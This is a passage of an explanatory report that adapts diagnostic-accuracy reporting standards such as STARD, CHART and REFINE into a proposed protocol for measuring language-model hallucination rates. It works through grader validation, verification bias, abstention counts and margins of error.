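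The 2015 version of the checklist has 30 items. In a hallucination test, the automated grader corresponds to the index test, because it checks each output for a condition. Careful human labels correspond to the reference standard, and the hallucination rate to how common the disease is.

| STARD asks for | Items | Equivalent in a hallucination test |
|---|---|---|
| How, where and when the researchers found participants | 6–9 | Where the prompts came from, and which outputs people checked |
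| The index test, in enough detail to repeat it | 10a | The grader's version and instructions |
| The reference standard, and why the researchers chose it | 10b, 11 | The labelling guidelines and the sources people could consult |
| Cut-offs, and whether the researchers set them in advance | 12 | The score at which an output counts as a hallucination |
| Blinding | 13 | Whether people labelled outputs without seeing the grader's verdict |
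| Handling of indeterminate and missing results | 15, 16 | Handling of abstentions, uncheckable claims and failed requests |
| A flow diagram | 19 | The number of prompts, responses and graded answers at each stage |
| Index test results against the reference standard, and accuracy with intervals | 23, 24 | The grader's verdicts against human labels, and its accuracy with intervals |

Blinding matters because someone who has seen the grader's verdict may be inclined to agree with it, which makes the grader look more accurate. Cut-offs also matter because a tester who tries several can choose the one that gives the most attractive rate.

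The way researchers count indeterminate results can change a test's apparent accuracy considerably. Suppose a scan is positive in 80 of 100 patients with a disease, negative in 10 and unreadable in 10. Its sensitivity is 89% if the researchers drop the unreadable scans and 80% if they count them as misses. Researchers measuring hallucination rates make the same choice when they decide whether to leave a model's abstentions in the denominator.

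The flow diagram makes such choices visible. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* describes it as giving the number of patients at each stage, the reasons for exclusions and the distribution of test results. A reader can see whether 10 unreadable scans disappeared between one stage and the next.

### Spectrum bias and verification bias

Spectrum bias arises when the patients in a study are easier or harder to diagnose than those who will receive the test in practice. If all the ill patients have advanced disease and everyone else is a healthy volunteer, almost any test will look accurate.

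The same thing happens to a grader validated mainly on blatant hallucinations. Suppose it catches 95% of blatant hallucinations and 50% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is about 0.91 on a validation set where 90% of the hallucinations are blatant, but about 0.64 on a real test where only 30% are. If the true hallucination rate is 10% and the grader raises no false alarms, it will flag 6.4% of outputs. Correcting that figure with the sensitivity from the validation set gives only 7.0%.

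Verification bias arises when the result of the index test affects who receives the reference standard. Doctors often reserve biopsies for patients with a suspicious scan, so a patient with a clean scan and a hidden tumour never counts as a miss. Testers create the same bias if they ask experts to check mainly the outputs the grader flagged.

| | Hallucinated | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 60 | 90 |
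| Grader passes | 40 | 810 |

The grader's sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 90%. Suppose experts check all 150 flagged outputs but only a random tenth of the 850 that passed. On average, they will find 4 hallucinations and 81 sound outputs in that tenth. The sensitivity calculated from the checked outputs alone is 60/64, or 94%, and the specificity is 81/171, or 47%.

A tester who recorded how the experts' sample was drawn can correct the sensitivity by counting each checked output from the passed group ten times. This estimate will be imprecise because it depends on about four hallucinations. If the experts checked none of the passed outputs, the tester can't estimate the sensitivity.

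### Whether checklists improve reporting

STARD has improved reporting only modestly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations of the 2003 version which found that articles reported, on average, 1.4 more of its 25 items.

The journal *Radiology* made such checklists mandatory in February 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use*, scored 39 of its diagnostic studies from 2015 and 27 from 2019. The median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29 items (they left one out). Some items improved far more than others.

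| Item reported | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% |
| Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience sample | 56% | 93% |
| Blinding of those who assessed the reference standard | 26% | 37% |
| Handling of missing data | 31% | 22% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 28% | 22% |
| Index test results against the reference standard | 5% | 11% |

Use of flow diagrams may have improved most because an editor can see at a glance whether an article has one. Reporting of indeterminate results fell from 11 of 39 articles to 6 of 27, which could easily be chance, but the requirement clearly didn't solve the problem. This suggests that a protocol for hallucination tests should require a flow diagram with a box for abstentions, because a general request to discuss them would probably have little effect.

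The study can't establish how much of the improvement came from the new rule. It had no comparison journal, and Stahl and colleagues scored the 2015 articles against a checklist that came out in late October of that year, after most of the articles had appeared. Reporting elsewhere is similar. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and only five mentioned following STARD.

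A complete checklist can also describe an experiment that never took place. In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) examined the files from the researcher's own comparison of two prompts on five families of models that read chest X-rays. All 60 requests to Claude were labelled with one of the two prompts but had used a third. Four X-rays had gone to the models with light and dark reversed, and the software had logged two empty files as successful responses. Kozłowski could correct the arithmetic but couldn't recover a prompt comparison that had never run, and withdrew the original performance claims.

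The audit is a good reason to save the exact text sent to the model, along with a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), even though one audit doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Kozłowski proposes automatic checks of this kind, but nobody has yet tried the full set on a new study.

### Guidelines for AI and chatbot studies

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of STARD with minimum criteria for studies of AI-centred diagnostic tests. Its 40 items, listed in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, include several that STARD lacks. Researchers must report who annotated the data and how experienced the annotators were, how the software was developed, and whether the cases match the population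 the software is meant for. They must also state whether they stored the outputs so that others can audit them.

These items work well for validating a hallucination grader, because people can check the grader's verdict on each output. They don't define a hallucination or specify whether a long answer counts as one case or as twenty separate claims.

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise clinical evidence. The CHART Collaborative reviewed 137 such studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions (*Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, 2025). It then surveyed 531 people from medicine, AI research, publishing and other fields, and settled on 12 reporting items with 39 subitems. Researchers must give the model's version, the prompts,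 the date and place of the queries and every response. They must also define the reference standard and state whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were assessing.

CHART requires researchers to describe how responses differed from the reference standard, but none of its items defines hallucination or specifies a unit or denominator. Its flow diagram separates valid responses from "missing/invalid" ones without indicating where a refusal belongs. The diagram also has a space for the number of automated evaluators, but the checklist doesn't require researchers to validate them against human evaluators.

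A broader guideline, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), followed in February 2026. Its 44 items cover the model, prompts, randomness, data, evaluation of outputs and use in practice. The paper argues that STARD-AI and similar guidelines give little attention to prompts and to the randomness of a model's answers. REFINE therefore asks researchers to report settings such as temperature, which controls how random the wording is, and the risk that the model saw the test data in training.

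REFINE is better suited than STARD-AI to explaining why two runs of the same test disagree. But it is a guideline for documenting a study, so two teams could both follow it and still count different events as hallucinations. It is also less tested than CHART, which was tested in draft on ten published studies. REFINE had no formal pilot with outside users, and 68% of its developers specialised in AI for radiology.

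### Official guidance on benchmarks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark practice, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance on choosing and running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on March 31, but international guidance from July still linked to the draft.

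According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises testers to consider publishing results for each test item as well as averages, and to qualify their claims. It lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, want NIST to go further by making repeated runs a basic requirement and having testers report how severe the failures were.

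A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. It uses the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can break down the variation in scores and estimate the difficulty of each item. NIST has also asked for comments on an outline of a proposed standard for AI testing.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. It advises outside organisations that test models to define what they are measuring before they start, use the same grader and scoring rules for every model, and check the grader against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends running each item several times, reporting the uncertainty and keeping the records of both the model and the grader.

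These instructions are sound for most of a hallucination test, but the document excludes both the interpretation of results and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A hallucination rate depends partly on how readily the model answers when it is unsure, which is a propensity. A tester could therefore follow the guidance fully and still have no rule for counting abstentions.

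### A protocol for hallucination rates

The protocol in the table combines medical and AI guidance. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Topic | What the tester reports | Where the item comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Written criteria for suspected, probable and confirmed hallucinations, and the source of truth | Epidemiological case definitions; CHART item 7a |
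| Unit and severity | Whether the count is of claims, responses or questions, with serious errors listed separately | STARD item 21a; Asgari and colleagues; Princeton University |
| Prompts | Their source, how the tester selected them, and the share and error rate of each type | STARD items 6–9; STARD-AI item 28; direct standardisation |
| System | Model version, tools, settings, full instructions and dates | CHART items 3a, 5b and 6b; REFINE |
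| Abstentions | Separate counts of "I don't know" answers, safety refusals and technical failures, in a flow diagram | STARD items 15, 16 and 19 |
| Grader | Version, instructions and cut-off, with its verdicts set against blinded human labels on a random sample | STARD items 10, 12, 13 and 23; International Network; Lee and colleagues |
| Repeated runs | Runs per prompt, the mean error rate, and the share of prompts that ever fail | CHART item 9a; Princeton University; Kelly and colleagues |
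| Intervals | A margin of error for every rate, allowing for repeated prompts and grader errors | STARD item 24; NIST; Lee and colleagues |
| Denominators | The raw counts, and error rates over all questions, attempted answers and responses that were not correct | STARD item 23; Bang and colleagues; Jackson and colleagues |

Specialists may object that a common definition will miss what matters in their field. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, for example, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) used an automated system to score answers to medical questions from a doctor and from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The doctor's answers got the worse hallucination score, mainly because the system rated them as much denser in factual claims. The doctor also cited no sources and, when pressed to name one, replied "med school". The study is small,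 with one doctor and 64 questions across medicine and politics, but it shows how a scoring rule can penalise the way an expert normally speaks.

STARD's developers faced a similar objection, since scans and blood tests differ in many ways. They kept a single checklist because they thought more journals would accept it, and allowed other groups to add guidance for particular uses, such as dementia. Hallucination testers could likewise share a common count of false claims and add categories for each field. A legal test might add a category for real cases cited for the wrong point.

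NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) goes further by helping each organisation design its own assessment. That suits a hospital choosing a product, but two hospitals with different assessments couldn't compare their hallucination rates unless part of the test was the same.

CHART's item on prompts asks researchers to publish them, which supports openness but could let a developer cheat by training a model on them. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, initially for models that handle images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*.

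A team can game a benchmark without seeing its test data by submitting many models and learning from the scores which changes help. Norman and colleagues cite a 2015 image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models, more than all the other entrants combined. They therefore want open benchmarks that developers can run themselves before submitting a model to a public test.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish the selection method and a sample of the prompts, keep the rest hidden, and limit how often each developer can submit. The tester could publish a checksum of the hidden prompts at the start so that auditors could later confirm nobody had changed them. When the prompts need replacing, the tester should run several models on both the old and new sets so that readers can compare results across the change.

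Validating the grader is probably the most expensive item. The students who checked claims for HalluHard needed about ten hours for 120 claims, so 360 claims of that kind would take about 30 hours. At $300 an hour, within the range Norman and colleagues give for experts, that would cost $9,000. Checking short answers that have verified references would take much less time.

Norman and colleagues reply that such sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many teams can share and reuse the experts' work. This is a good argument for sharing expert-written questions and reference answers. It is weaker for grader validation, because a new model makes new kinds of error and, as Fiedler found, a grader can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. A small organisation that cannot afford new labels for every model can still have people label 100 random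 answers and report the result with its margin of error, which is about 7 percentage points either way for a rate near 15%.

### The protocol applied to 1,000 questions

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 short factual questions once each. The grader marks 620 answers correct, 30 partly correct and 130 incorrect, and records 220 abstentions. The tester publishes these four counts and the following rates.

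| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 780 / 1,000 | 78.0% | 2.6 |
| Errors, out of all questions | 130 / 1,000 | 13.0% | 2.1 |
| Errors, out of attempted answers | 130 / 780 | 16.7% | 2.6 |
| Errors, out of all responses that were not correct | 130 / 380 | 34.2% | 4.8 |

Readers can also use the four counts to apply their own rules. For example, counting partly correct answers as errors gives 160 errors in 780 attempts, or 20.5%.

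The flow diagram separates abstentions by cause. Suppose the model said it didn't know in 190 cases, and a safety filter blocked the question in the other 30. The blocked questions provide no evidence of whether the model could have answered them, so a reader might prefer to exclude them. Coverage would then be 80.4%, and the last rate in the table would rise from 34.2% to 37.1%. The error rate among attempted answers would stay at 16.7%.

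Next, the tester validates the grader. People label 360 other attempted answers, drawn at random from the same model's answers to similar questions. They do not see the grader's verdicts.

| | People find an error | People find no error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 54 | 9 |
| Grader passes | 6 | 291 |

The grader's sensitivity is 54/60, or 0.90, and its specificity is 291/300, or 0.97. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives an error rate among attempted answers of

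(0.167 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 15.7%.

The 130 flagged answers probably include about 20 false alarms, while the grader missed about 12 real errors. The corrected rate is only one percentage point lower than the apparent rate, but its margin of error is wider, at 3.8 points instead of 2.6, because the grader's accuracy is uncertain.

The corrected error rate across all questions is 12.3%. The rate among responses that were not correct is harder to adjust, because its denominator also depends on the grader. A false alarm stays in the denominator if the answer was really partly correct, but leaves it if the answer was fully correct. Even if the grader identified every abstention correctly, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 34%, depending on how it confused the other categories. The tester would have to publish the validation results for all four categories to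 narrow that range.

The tiers of certainty add little here, because every question has a verified answer. In a test of long answers, each tier would need its own row. Severity still matters, so if 26 of the 130 errors could cause real harm, the tester would report serious errors in 3.3% of attempted answers.

A single run can't establish how many questions the model would get wrong at least once over repeated runs. The Princeton researchers used five runs per question. With five runs and the same mean error rate of 13%, the share of questions answered wrongly at least once could be anywhere from 13% to 50%, depending on how the errors are spread across questions. The tester also can't treat the 5,000 responses as 5,000 independent questions. That would give a margin of 0.9 points around the 13%, but the margin would still be 2.1 points if the same questions failed in every run.

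Journalists and marketing departments will quote a single number anyway. From these results, the model's developer could advertise an error rate of 13.0% while a competitor cited 34.2%. No protocol can prevent that, but testers can make it harder by naming their main measure before they run the test. Similarly, Bossuyt and colleagues added study hypotheses to STARD because, without them, researchers may interpret whatever they find generously.

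For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, the most useful short summary would be that the model attempted 78% of the questions and got about 16% of those wrong. The summary should include the share attempted because a model can lower its error rate by abstaining.
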